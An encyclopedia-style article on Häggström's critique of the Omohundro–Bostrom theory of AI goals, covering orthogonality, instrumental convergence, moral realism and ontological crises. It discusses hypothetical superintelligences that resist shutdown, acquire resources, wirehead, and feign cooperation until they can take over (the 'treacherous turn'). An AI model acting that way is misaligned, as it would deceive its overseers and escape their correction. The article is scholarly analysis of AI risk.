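# Häggström's challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework of AI motivations

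## The theory Häggström set out to test

*Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* is a paper by Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. It appeared online in the journal *Foresight* on 25 October 2018 and in print in March 2019 (volume 21, number 1, pages 153–166). Häggström uses the standard tools of analytic philosophy to probe the main theory of what a superintelligence would want. A superintelligence is a machine that vastly outperforms humans across the full range of cognitive skills. He finds several criticisms that call the theory's validity and scope into question, but judges them far from conclusive.

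Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. In his blog post *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy* (2020), Häggström calls it a small step from there to the conclusion that everything then depends on the machines' motivations. He adds that academics ignored the matter almost entirely for half a century. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro was one of the first to work on it seriously. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom reworked that idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and joined it to a claim about how intelligence relates to goals. Häggström named the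 combination the Omohundro–Bostrom theory.

### The two theses

The theory depends on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues only as a means to its final goals. If someone works overtime to pay for sailing trips, and sails for the sake of sailing, then working overtime is an instrumental goal and sailing is a final one.

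In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom claims that an agent's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently of each other. He words this cautiously, saying that a mind of almost any intelligence could "in principle" have "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Because such skill can serve any end, he pictures intelligence and motivation as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. One such agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating the decimals of pi.

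Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than skill at planning. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this indifference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be excellent at planning, and the thesis covers only planning.

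The hedges in the thesis matter throughout Häggström's treatment of it. "More or less" leaves room for exceptions, and Bostrom gives some himself: a very dim system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, take the phrase to mean that the thesis describes what is typically possible, rather than an infallible principle. They also separate a strong version, which holds in every environment, from a weak one, which holds in at least one. "In principle" limits the claim to logical possibility, so a given combination of mind and goal may still be hard to build. Bostrom says that engineers who knew how to construct a superintelligence might still struggle to give it the goal they had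 chosen. He expects simple goals to be easier to install than anything resembling human values.

The instrumental convergence thesis concerns the means by which agents pursue their final goals. Some instrumental values, in Bostrom's words, are "convergent in the sense that their attainment would increase the chances" of an agent reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The wording is again cautious ("wide range", "many", "likely"). Miller and colleagues point out that we don't know what a random stranger cares about most, but it is a fair guess that the stranger values health and money, because these help with almost anything. The guess is still a good one even though a few people want neither.

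Bostrom prefers not to use Omohundro's term "drives" because it suggests an urge, whereas the convergence is supposed to come from reasoning alone. He points out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would call that a drive.

### A machine that wants only paperclips

The standard example, which Häggström takes from Bostrom, is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. The theory is about what such a machine would have reason to do even though it has no greed, fear of death or dislike of people.

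It would protect itself, because it makes no more paperclips if somebody switches it off. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, makes the same argument about a robot built to win chess games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to resist the people who assume they can always unplug it, and nothing in a pure chess goal counts against harming them. Bostrom adds, however, that software that can copy itself need not care about any particular copy, as long as something continues the work.

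In his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016), Häggström suggested that a superintelligence might stop people from unplugging it by threatening them with terrible punishments. The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström (2016), reviewing the book, was unpersuaded. He argued that the threats are empty once the machine is unplugged, and that a jailer can hold a prisoner who is far cleverer than the jailer. This is a fair point about whether the machine could defend itself, but it does not affect the convergence thesis, which is about what the machine would have reason to attempt.

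The machine would also try to improve itself, since a more capable mind finds better ways of making paperclips. Omohundro notes that efficiency improvements are best made early, because each one takes resources once and benefits the system for the rest of its life. This tendency has limits. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and Bostrom cites the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. But the paperclip machine's goal has no upper bound, and if it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, greater intelligence could give it an enormous advantage.

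The machine can always use more resources too, because paperclips consist of matter and making them takes energy, factories and computation. Bostrom argues that it need not stop at one planet, since building and launching a single self-replicating space probe could start a process that gradually brings in a large part of the observable universe. Even a modest goal may not prevent this. A machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then spend further resources on repeatedly checking the count, as long as doing so didn't interfere with its goals. Human bodies are matter too, so in the example's well-known ending, the machine converts the solar system and everyone in it into paperclips.

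Finally, a weak paperclip machine would have reason to hide all this. In a June 2015 blog post, Häggström argues that people who understood the plan would shut the machine down, and that a smart machine would foresee this and behave cooperatively until nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. It depends on more conditions than the other instrumental goals, because it arises only while humans still hold power and only if the machine's goal conflicts with theirs.

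The philosopher John Danaher compared belief in the treacherous turn with sceptical theism, the view that apparently pointless suffering may serve a divine purpose beyond human understanding. In both cases, a greater intelligence could make the world look quite unlike what it is, which would make it hard to learn anything from appearances. By this reasoning, an existing machine might already be concealing its abilities. Danaher left open whether the comparison reduces Bostrom's position to absurdity or justifies extreme caution. Häggström called it highly worrying and said he did not know what to make of it.

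### Why the old goal usually wins

The list of instrumental goals also includes goal integrity, the goal of keeping one's final goal unchanged. Several of Häggström's challenges bear on it. Häggström (2021) gives the clearest derivation in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

Suppose the paperclip machine considers whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal than making paperclips. To answer, it needs a criterion for what makes one goal better than another. Since it has not yet changed its goal, its criterion is still to maximise paperclips, so it compares how many paperclips would result from keeping that goal and from switching to ecosystems. A machine devoted to ecosystems would presumably make few paperclips, so in most situations the machine keeps its present goal.

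Greater intelligence does not change this reasoning and only helps the machine answer the paperclip question more accurately. Omohundro's chess robot would likewise resist anyone who tried to make it care about checkers as well, because checkers would take time away from chess. Bostrom regards goal integrity as in a sense more fundamental than survival. A machine can accept ceasing to exist if it expects a successor with the same goal, but if it survives with a different goal, it has failed by its earlier standard. The argument applies only to final goals, and an intelligent agent will revise its instrumental goals whenever it learns something useful.

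The word "usually" is there because an agent can sometimes serve its present goal best by giving it up, for instance when others will deal with it only if it does. The argument also assumes that the agent has a definite final goal and no other standard by which to judge a proposed replacement. If so, the conclusion follows almost mechanically, so someone who doubts the theory has good reason to examine this assumption first.

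### From the theses to the risk

The two theses play different roles in the case for AI risk. Orthogonality removes a reason for reassurance. If Bostrom is right, harmful or pointless goals are possible at any level of intelligence, so nobody can count on a superintelligence to develop the benevolence, curiosity and relative indifference to material things that people tend to associate with wisdom.

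Orthogonality alone is not very alarming, but combined with convergence it implies that even a machine that wants only to calculate pi could threaten people. More hardware means more decimals, so the machine has reason to take resources and to remove whatever might interfere. Both reasons apply to humans, who are physical resources and could become a threat. The machine might cooperate with people for years while that served the calculation, but Bostrom warns that it would stop as soon as it expected more decimals from destroying them.

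In the introduction to his paper, parts of which he quoted on his blog in October 2018, Häggström describes the theory's predictions as being about "what might plausibly happen under various circumstances", and he explicitly contrasts this with what will happen. Orthogonality is just as compatible with a superintelligence that values human welfare, and Bostrom thinks deliberate effort might produce one. Convergence does not reveal what any particular machine would do, since an observer could expect it to seek resources without knowing how. Predictions of this kind may be enough for an argument about risk, which requires only that the bad outcome be a real possibility. How plausible that outcome is depends on how far one can trust the theses.

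### Why a supporter looked for weak points

Häggström had used the theory for years before writing the paper. In his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (Häggström 2014), he presented the two theses as a cornerstone of the book, which he considered terribly important. *Here Be Dragons* has a section on the goals of a superintelligent machine that draws on Omohundro's 2008 paper. He also listed the theory among the keywords of *Thinking in advance about the last algorithm we ever need to invent* (Häggström 2018), a survey of the possibilities and risks of an AI breakthrough. But he had never been wholly convinced. In the June 2015 post he put his confidence in the theory below 100 per cent, though he found it plausible enough to take seriously and considered it the best and "pretty much only" theory available for predicting how superintelligent machines would behave.

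In the 2018 paper, Häggström writes that the future of humanity may depend on being able to predict AI goals, and that the Omohundro–Bostrom theory is the only available framework for doing so, which explains much of his motive for testing it. A mistake in the theory would affect most of what people conclude about the subject, and there would be no rival theory to check it against. He also observes that the theses lack the precision of mathematical theorems and are somewhat vague and tentative. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had similarly described the arguments for Omohundro's drives as intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and built formal models to give them some mathematical support.

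Häggström's own contribution was to collect reasons for doubt, "not with the intent of demonstrating that they are wrong or useless", as he says of the two theses, but mostly to underline that further work is needed to find out how valid they are and how far they apply. He presses them from four directions:

- Self-referential contradictions arise when a final goal is about the agent's own mind, as with a superintelligence whose goal is to be stupid.
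- The physics challenge comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), and asks whether a final goal can stay well defined in a world where everything is an arrangement of elementary particles.
- Moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, raises the possibility that a superintelligence would discover those truths and act on them whatever goal it started with.
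- Human motivations are messy enough to make one wonder whether intelligent agents need have stable final goals at all, a doubt that Bergström, whom Häggström thanks in the paper for advice, had already raised about people in his review.

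## Goals that contradict themselves and goals that physics leaves undefined

The orthogonality thesis has exceptions if there are final goals that no superintelligence could hold, and it matters how many such goals there are. Häggström's first two challenges each propose a group of them. The outline of a podcast interview, *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019), lists these challenges as "the problem of self-referential final goals" and "the problem of incoherent goals". Pursuing a self-referential goal may change the mind that holds it. An incoherent goal, such as sailing to the edge of a flat Earth, depends on concepts that do not fit the world.

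### A superintelligence that wants to be stupid

Suppose a superintelligent machine has only one final goal, to be stupid. Such a machine could exist, since skill at planning can serve any end. It would probably achieve its goal quickly, for instance by deleting most of its own software, and would then no longer be superintelligent. The combination is therefore possible at first but unstable. Bostrom accordingly treats this instability as a "dynamical" constraint, one on how a mind can develop over time, and applies it only to minds that can modify themselves. A machine with no access to its own code might remain superintelligent and never achieve its goal.

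Bostrom's example is of an "urgent" desire to be stupid. The urgency matters because a machine that wanted to be stupid for as long as possible could not, once stupid, stop anyone from repairing it. It would therefore have reason to gather resources and set up defences before giving up its intelligence. Until then it might behave much like a paperclip machine.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, count the goal of being stupid as an exception to both strong and weak orthogonality, and refer readers to Häggström's paper for more examples. The exception to weak orthogonality is debatable, because that thesis requires only one suitable environment, and a world where the machine cannot reach its own code seems to qualify. The classification depends on whether a combination of intelligence and goal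 has to last or only has to exist.

Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis at length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, but admits that "taken literally", it "is false". One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to be much less efficient. Another wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient, which indirectly leads to the same result. A third wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being that it could become. Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, there is a true statement that the system cannot prove. If the more intelligent being reasons like such a system, it cannot prove its own Gödel statement, so the agent would be unable to achieve its goal if it became that being.

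Armstrong excludes all goals of this kind, as well as goals so complicated that describing them would take five planets' worth of material or looking them up would take the agent twenty years. He then defends the restricted thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of feasible complexity and does not intrinsically refer to the agent's intelligence. This still allows unattainable goals. For example, an agent could want to disprove a basic rule of logic. It would soon realise that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do, and it could fail at that task for ever without becoming less intelligent.

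### How far the exception spreads

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, argues that Armstrong's exception is much broader than he suggests and covers any goal that refers to even one component of the agent's intelligence. The post accepts orthogonality in its strongest form for a machine that plays chess or Minecraft, because that machine acts on a world separate from itself. But a machine that tries to change the physical world is part of that world, and a powerful machine is too important a part for its model of the world to leave out. The post concludes that every such machine is an exception.

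In the practical argument, a machine uses a search process to look for actions that would fulfil its goal and a world model to predict what those actions would do. If the search process is much more capable than the world model, it may find that the easiest way to score well is to corrupt the model until the model predicts success, which researchers call wireheading. According to the post, programmers must add "don't break the world model" to the goal itself to prevent this, and if every workable goal needs that clause, goals cannot vary freely.

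Several commenters objected. One pointed out that an accurate model is already an instrumental goal, since a machine that wants to achieve something has reason to understand whatever affects it. Another described a machine that judges each plan by its present, uncorrupted model. Such a machine would reject a plan to tamper with the model because it would see that the plan produces few real paperclips. If a machine does tamper with its paperclip counter, its goal was presumably to maximise the count. In their preprint, Miller and colleagues likewise explain wireheading as a case in which people were mistaken about the machine's final goal. This explanation is consistent with the thesis, but it also suggests that an engineer could easily install the wrong goal.

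A more basic problem with the post is that a machine can appear in its own model without appearing in its own goal. The paperclip machine's model has to include where it is and what it can do, but its goal covers only paperclips, and a universe full of paperclips would satisfy that goal even with no machine in it. The exception therefore stays about as narrow as Armstrong made it.

### Why counting goals does not help

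For every ordinary goal G, such as making paperclips, there is a self-defeating goal, "G, and be stupid." There are therefore at least as many self-defeating goals as ordinary ones. This makes it difficult to say what "rare" means in the reply that self-defeating goals are rare and that the hedges in Bostrom's thesis already cover them.

Both collections are infinite, so comparing them requires a rule for weighting their members. A natural rule would favour goals with short descriptions, for example by halving a goal's weight for every extra binary digit in its description. Each partner would then have 1/1,024 of the original goal's weight if the words "and be stupid" take ten digits, or a quarter if they take two. The comparison therefore depends on the language used to describe the goals, which the orthogonality thesis does not specify.

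A better reply is that the argument about risk requires only that some dangerous goals be compatible with superintelligence, so it does not need these ones. The plain paperclip goal contains no clause about the machine's own mind, and it is no less possible because a strange variant with such a clause exists. Self-defeating goals are also unlikely in practice, since, as Armstrong remarks, it is hard to see how an agent that wanted to be less efficient could have become intelligent.

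Such a goal also would not necessarily make a machine harmless. A machine that wanted paperclips and also wanted to be stupid could build a second superintelligence to make the paperclips and then dismantle its own mind. A LessWrong commenter raised the general possibility that an agent with a self-referential goal would build a separate optimiser, and the post's author agreed that it would if it could.

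Self-reference therefore refutes a version of orthogonality that allows no exceptions, but Bostrom never proposed that version. It also produces exceptions to instrumental convergence. A machine that wants to be stupid has no lasting reason to improve itself. In an example from Bostrom, a machine whose final goal is to become an agent motivated by compassion has a reason to change its goals. But the convergence thesis never covered every final goal, so a few exceptions do little to weaken it.

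### Souls and particles

The physics challenge could affect far more goals, including many that people might give to a machine. Nine days after the date on Tegmark's paper, Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, called it "a very interesting critique" of goal integrity. He later made the paper one of the foundations of his discussion of machine goals in *Here Be Dragons*.

Tegmark starts from the theory's own assumptions that a machine has reason both to improve its model of the world and to keep its goal. He suggests that few people would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ if they knew it would make them want to kill their loved ones. But he sees a tension between the two incentives, because a programmer has to state the goal in the concepts available at the time, and a better model may not include them.

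Tegmark's example is a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. At first it tries to make people more compassionate and to increase church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that souls do not exist. The usual argument for goal integrity no longer helps, because the machine cannot compare how many souls would go to heaven if it kept or replaced its goal when there are no souls to count. Tegmark thinks that other goals, such as maximising "the meaningfulness of human life", might also turn out to be undefined.

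Tegmark also worries that a machine which understood itself might come to regard its goal as banal. Evolution shaped humans to pass on their genes, but human brains do not calculate how many offspring each action will produce. They rely on rough substitutes, such as desires for sex and sweet food, which people now satisfy with contraceptives and diet soda. Tegmark suggests that a machine might subvert its programmed goal in the same way. This comparison is weaker than the example of the souls. Most people never had reproduction as their final goal, so contraception does not show an agent abandoning a goal it held. It does show that a design process can produce an agent whose goals differ from the ones the process was selecting for, which is a serious problem for engineers but not evidence against goal integrity.

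A chess program has a clear goal because the game has fixed rules and an end. A goal for the whole future of the universe would have to stay well defined whatever physicists discover. Tegmark argues that, quantum effects aside, a truly well-defined goal of this kind would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time. But time may not have an end, and if the particles reached that arrangement earlier, it would typically not last.

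An alternative is a function that scores how good every possible arrangement of particles in the universe is. There are more than a googolplex of these arrangements (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). Most contain no stars, planets or people, so human preferences give little guidance on how to score them. Tegmark traces words such as "good", "beautiful" and "meaningful" to the evolutionary history of one species, and sees no guarantee that a superintelligence could define them rigorously.

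Tegmark lists some quantities that physics probably can define, including entropy, the computational capacity of the universe, and the fraction of all matter that makes up a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli*. None is attractive as a final goal. Maximising entropy leads towards a uniform, unchanging universe. Maximising the amount of consciousness could favour ten billion people in unbearable suffering over nine billion happy ones. Tegmark concludes that nobody has yet found a final goal for the universe that "appears both definable and desirable". Since humans are probably not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, he expects that a machine with a rigorously defined goal could pursue it better by eliminating them.

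The challenge also exposes an assumption in Armstrong's case for orthogonality, that the goal can be measured. In his argument about ideal agents, he pairs a measurable goal with a reward signal and gives the signal to AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises whatever reward it receives. He notes that measuring a goal raises the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a system's symbols come to refer to things in the world, but sets the problem aside. If Tegmark is right, many of the goals people care about may not be defined well enough to pair with a reward signal.

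### Translating a goal into new concepts

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) named the problem three years before Tegmark's paper and proposed a partial solution. De Blanc uses "ontology" to mean the model in which an agent describes its environment. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its original goal may not be well defined. His example is a machine that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Classical physics explains temperature by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all.

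One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal entirely by the agent's sensory inputs, as AIXI does with its reward signal, because those inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build a machine care about its effects on the world, and the machine might manipulate a signal that represents those effects.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. Suppose that the old model assigns a utility U(t) to each state t. For every state s in the new model, the translation gives a probability φ(t | s) that s corresponds to the old state t. The new utility of s is then an average of the old utilities:

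U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U(t), summed over all old states t.

The hard part is finding φ. De Blanc looks for translations in both directions between the old and new models that let each simulate the other as accurately as possible. If one translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the result back, it should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar sensory inputs. A formula adds up the mismatches, and a computer searches for the pair of translations with the lowest total.

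De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then learns that there are five. The best result from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It split the new middle location almost equally between the two old ones, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated goal gave a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everywhere else, which is what most people would expect.

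This shows that a change of model need not destroy a goal, but the example is easy because the two corridors have nearly the same structure and the agent can see when it has reached an end. No part of a scientific model of the brain corresponds to a soul in the way that one end of a corridor corresponds to another. A search for the best match may return something even when every match is poor, so the machine could end up with a definite goal that its designers would not recognise. Even in the corridor, separate runs produced several different solutions. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and becomes impractical for large ones.

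Programmers could also prepare for a crisis. Miller and colleagues point out that a machine whose goal is to do one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false does not have to change that goal when it finds the answer. The soul-saving machine could have a similar clause telling it what to do if there are no souls. Häggström suggested that a machine instructed to follow objective morality could likewise shut itself down if it found that no such morality existed. But programmers would have to anticipate which of their concepts might fail. De Blanc's answer was to have the translation method cover many possible models before anyone switches the machine on, but this again depends on having a method that works.

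### A machine with a broken goal

Tegmark's standard may also be stricter than an agent needs. A machine choosing between two plans must compare their likely outcomes, but it does not have to rank every possible arrangement of particles. It can tell that a full warehouse contains more paperclips than an empty one, and act accordingly, even if physics may not settle whether a half-straightened piece of wire is still a paperclip. Vagueness causes more trouble as the machine grows more powerful, because it has reason to look for the objects that are easiest to make and still count as paperclips. If microscopic loops of wire count, it will make those. An approximate goal may therefore be enough to guide a superintelligence while still failing to capture what people meant by it.

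The case of the souls is harder because the central concept refers to nothing, but the machine would not necessarily stop. Suppose it still assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the existence of souls, and every outcome in a world without souls has the same utility. Those worlds then give it no reason to prefer one action to another, so its choices depend entirely on the possibility that souls exist. It would keep trying to save souls, perhaps after taking over a large share of the world's resources to check whether it had made a mistake. If it were certain that there were no souls, its behaviour would depend on details of its software. It might shut down, but it might also go on increasing church attendance or follow whatever arbitrary numbers its broken goal produced.

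Tegmark's challenge therefore does more damage to the Omohundro–Bostrom theory than self-reference does. It weakens orthogonality because a sufficiently intelligent machine may be unable to hold goals that rest on mistaken concepts, and these could include many of the goals people would most like it to have. Within the convergence thesis, it mainly affects goal integrity, since a machine cannot simply preserve a goal whose meaning has become unclear. It has much less effect on the reasons to survive and acquire resources, because survival and resources are useful under almost any interpretation of the goal, and while the machine works out which one to adopt.

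## Would a superintelligence discover morality and obey it?

Tegmark's challenge concerns goals that stop making sense as a machine learns more. Häggström's third challenge also covers goals that stay clear, such as maximising paperclips. A superintelligence might give up such a goal because it discovered that the goal was morally wrong.

In a footnote to a 2014 blog post, Häggström noted that many people new to the subject suggest some version of the idea that an unknown principle of nature may ensure that any sufficiently intelligent creature will discover objective morality and act on it. He guessed that no such principle exists, but didn't find the idea implausible enough to rule out. If such a principle exists, both the orthogonality thesis and the principle of goal integrity are false.

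### What would have to be true

In his 2021 article, drawing on the *Foresight* paper, Häggström lists the conditions that must all hold:

- **Moral realism:** there are objective moral truths.
- **Moral cognitivism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what those truths are.
- **Moral internalism:** knowing those truths compels any sufficiently intelligent agent to act on them.

Häggström calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He uses "moral cognitivism" in an unusual way, to mean that moral truths are knowable. In metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, the term normally means that moral judgements express beliefs, which can be true or false, rather than attitudes such as approval. Someone could accept that and still think that no mind will ever find out which moral beliefs are true.

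If moral realism is false, the machine has no moral truths to discover. It could learn everything about human moral opinions without finding that any of them was objectively correct.

If moral truths exist but are not knowable, the machine may settle on a false morality. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. One reason for doubt is that careful reasoning may only make beliefs consistent with each other, so a machine that started from mistaken intuitions could become perfectly coherent and still be wrong. Even if people could build such systems, the Tall Order requires every sufficiently intelligent machine to be able to find the answers, including machines that nobody designed for moral philosophy.

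If internalism is false, the machine may know what is right without being motivated to do it. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, sees a "decent chance" that humans and AI would agree on moral values if realism were true. But she points out that recognising an obligation does not force anyone to fulfil it. Unlike physical laws, moral laws can be broken, and people often break ones they accept.

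Philosophers disagree about these conditions. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. Many internalists also hold only a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and other motives can still outweigh them. But the Tall Order requires a motive strong enough to override others in a mind quite unlike a human one.

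### Bostrom's replies

The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and still want only paperclips. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine's desire for paperclips might be strong enough to override any motivation its moral beliefs produce. Alternatively, it might be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs, or have a mind so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

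Bostrom adds that even if anyone who fully comprehends the moral facts must act on them, a machine could be excellent at planning but lack some faculty that full comprehension requires.

These replies show how the Tall Order could fail, without establishing that it does. For example, an overriding desire for paperclips is possible only if the strongest form of internalism is false. Also, if humans can comprehend moral facts, a machine that lacks the faculty to do so seems to fall short of the definition of a superintelligence. It might still be powerful enough to be dangerous, but "intelligence" in the orthogonality thesis would then mean something narrower than it does in "superintelligence".

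### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, build their criticism on this difference. They reduce the standard argument for AI risk to two premises:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and humans would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a machine needs general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. Orthogonality holds for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion that AI threatens humanity does not follow.

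One could try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. Müller and Cannon object that chess and Go programs already have superhuman instrumental intelligence and endanger nobody, because they have no knowledge of the world beyond the board. To be dangerous, a chess machine would have to reason beyond the game and realise that its electricity supply matters. If it can do that, they see no reason it could not also consider whether winning is worthwhile. Humans often do this, as when an adult lets a small child win because an enjoyable game matters more.

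Müller and Cannon use the example of AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. On the standard view, they say, this machine can think that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it supposedly cannot think that killing all humans has negative utility, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this distinction between accessible and inaccessible thoughts arbitrary.

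Häggström replies that "accessible" has two meanings. A claim is weakly accessible to a machine that can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible to one that can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that humans can, so every thought on both lists is weakly accessible. But greater intelligence can make a claim less accessible in the strong sense. For example, a more intelligent machine is less able to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false.

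Häggström argues that for a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games. If killing all humans would not change the number of wins, the killing has zero utility. Good reasoning would therefore lead the machine to reject the claim that the killing has negative utility.

A moral realist will object that "negative utility" should not depend on the machine's goal. Häggström tries definitions that don't, such as more violations of the Ten Commandments, or a lower total of pleasure minus suffering in the world. Under such a definition, the machine could accept that killing all humans has negative utility. But he expects that it would kill them anyway, because it cares about Go and not about the commandments. Under any definition, moral knowledge changes the machine's behaviour only if it also motivates the machine.

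Müller and Cannon consider the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation. They answer that supporters of the risk argument would have to justify this extra assumption, and that it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. It is fair to ask supporters for a justification, but the assumption hardly replaces the thesis, because a machine that knows what is right and pursues something else is an example of what the thesis allows.

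One of the two philosophers also invited criticism on LessWrong, in the thread *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. To make the Go machine's outlook easier to imagine, a commenter described a woman who is certain that someone has locked all real people in secret prisons, that the "people" around her are unconscious simulations, and that the prisoners will be tortured forever unless white wins a particular game of Go. She would bribe, seize power and destroy simulated people to make white win, and would not care whether the win was honourable. She could still answer questions about ethics correctly. Another commenter, a moral realist, granted that the machine might know its conduct was wrong, but asked how that knowledge would change its behaviour.

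### A machine that finds something worthier than paperclips

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström a similar question. Why couldn't such an intelligent paperclip machine see that preserving ecosystems was, by some more fundamental measure, a better goal than making paperclips, and switch?

Häggström answered that a machine that did this never had the final goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal must have been more like "make paperclips until you find something worthier, then do that instead". Lindenfors's machine is therefore different from the one in the thought experiment, whose only goal is to maximise paperclips.

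In the 2021 article, Häggström admits that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it". It assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of maximising paperclips, which is part of the theory he is defending. If the Tall Order is true, such a machine is impossible, because every sufficiently intelligent machine will behave as if its goal included the clause about finding something worthier.

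The answer also makes the theory hard to test. If every change of final goal counts as evidence that the original goal was different, no behaviour could show a machine abandoning its final goal for a moral reason. Defining final goals this way also doesn't tell an engineer whether it is possible to build a superintelligence whose goal lacks the extra clause.

### Understanding morality without caring about it

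Dung defends orthogonality by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. Under the thesis, a superintelligence could be better than any human at working out what it ought to do, and could even write the best papers on ethics, but might not care about acting morally. In a plain-language summary of the article, Dung uses the argument for goal integrity to explain why such a machine would usually keep its goal.

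This does not yet answer an internalist, who holds that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate. Dung therefore grants the strong version of internalism and argues that it still offers no protection. He considers amoralists, who understand moral theory very well but feel no pull to act on it. An amoralist could be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice. Strong internalists usually accept that such people can exist, but deny that their moral judgements are genuine. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would likewise imply only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

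Dung's argument creates a dilemma for supporters of the Tall Order. If moral knowledge includes motivation by definition, a machine that felt no motivation would lack moral knowledge however well it reasoned, and there would be less reason to think that intelligence alone could provide it. If internalism is instead a claim about how moral knowledge affects a mind, Dung's point about definitions does not refute it, but its supporters would have to explain how that knowledge could redirect a machine that cares only about something else.

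Dung also finds some evidence for orthogonality in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward its developers specify. Some game-playing systems have become very good at collecting meaningless rewards, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely. He leaves open whether the much broader abilities of a superintelligence could develop under almost any reward.

More capable current models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and say that capable models without such training do not show the same agreement. In nine studies totaling 3,895 participants, they found that people infer moral motivation from a machine's intelligence. That may be why the idea of a naturally moral superintelligence occurs to so many newcomers, and it is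 a reason not to count the idea's popularity as evidence.

In *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* (2025), a LessWrong contributor argues from moral realism against the orthogonality thesis. The argument is that intelligent agents tend to form true beliefs about reality. If there are moral facts, they are part of reality, so intelligent agents should tend to form true beliefs about them too. Believing that something is wrong gives an agent both a reason and a motive not to do it, so superintelligent agents will probably have moral goals.

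This argument is about what is likely, and its author accepts that a paperclip maximiser is still possible. The weakest step is from moral beliefs to goals. The author defends it mainly by claiming that moral beliefs give sufficiently rational agents some motivation, which other motives could outweigh. One commenter added that a machine only just able to overpower humanity might be far less intelligent than one that would come to act on moral truths.

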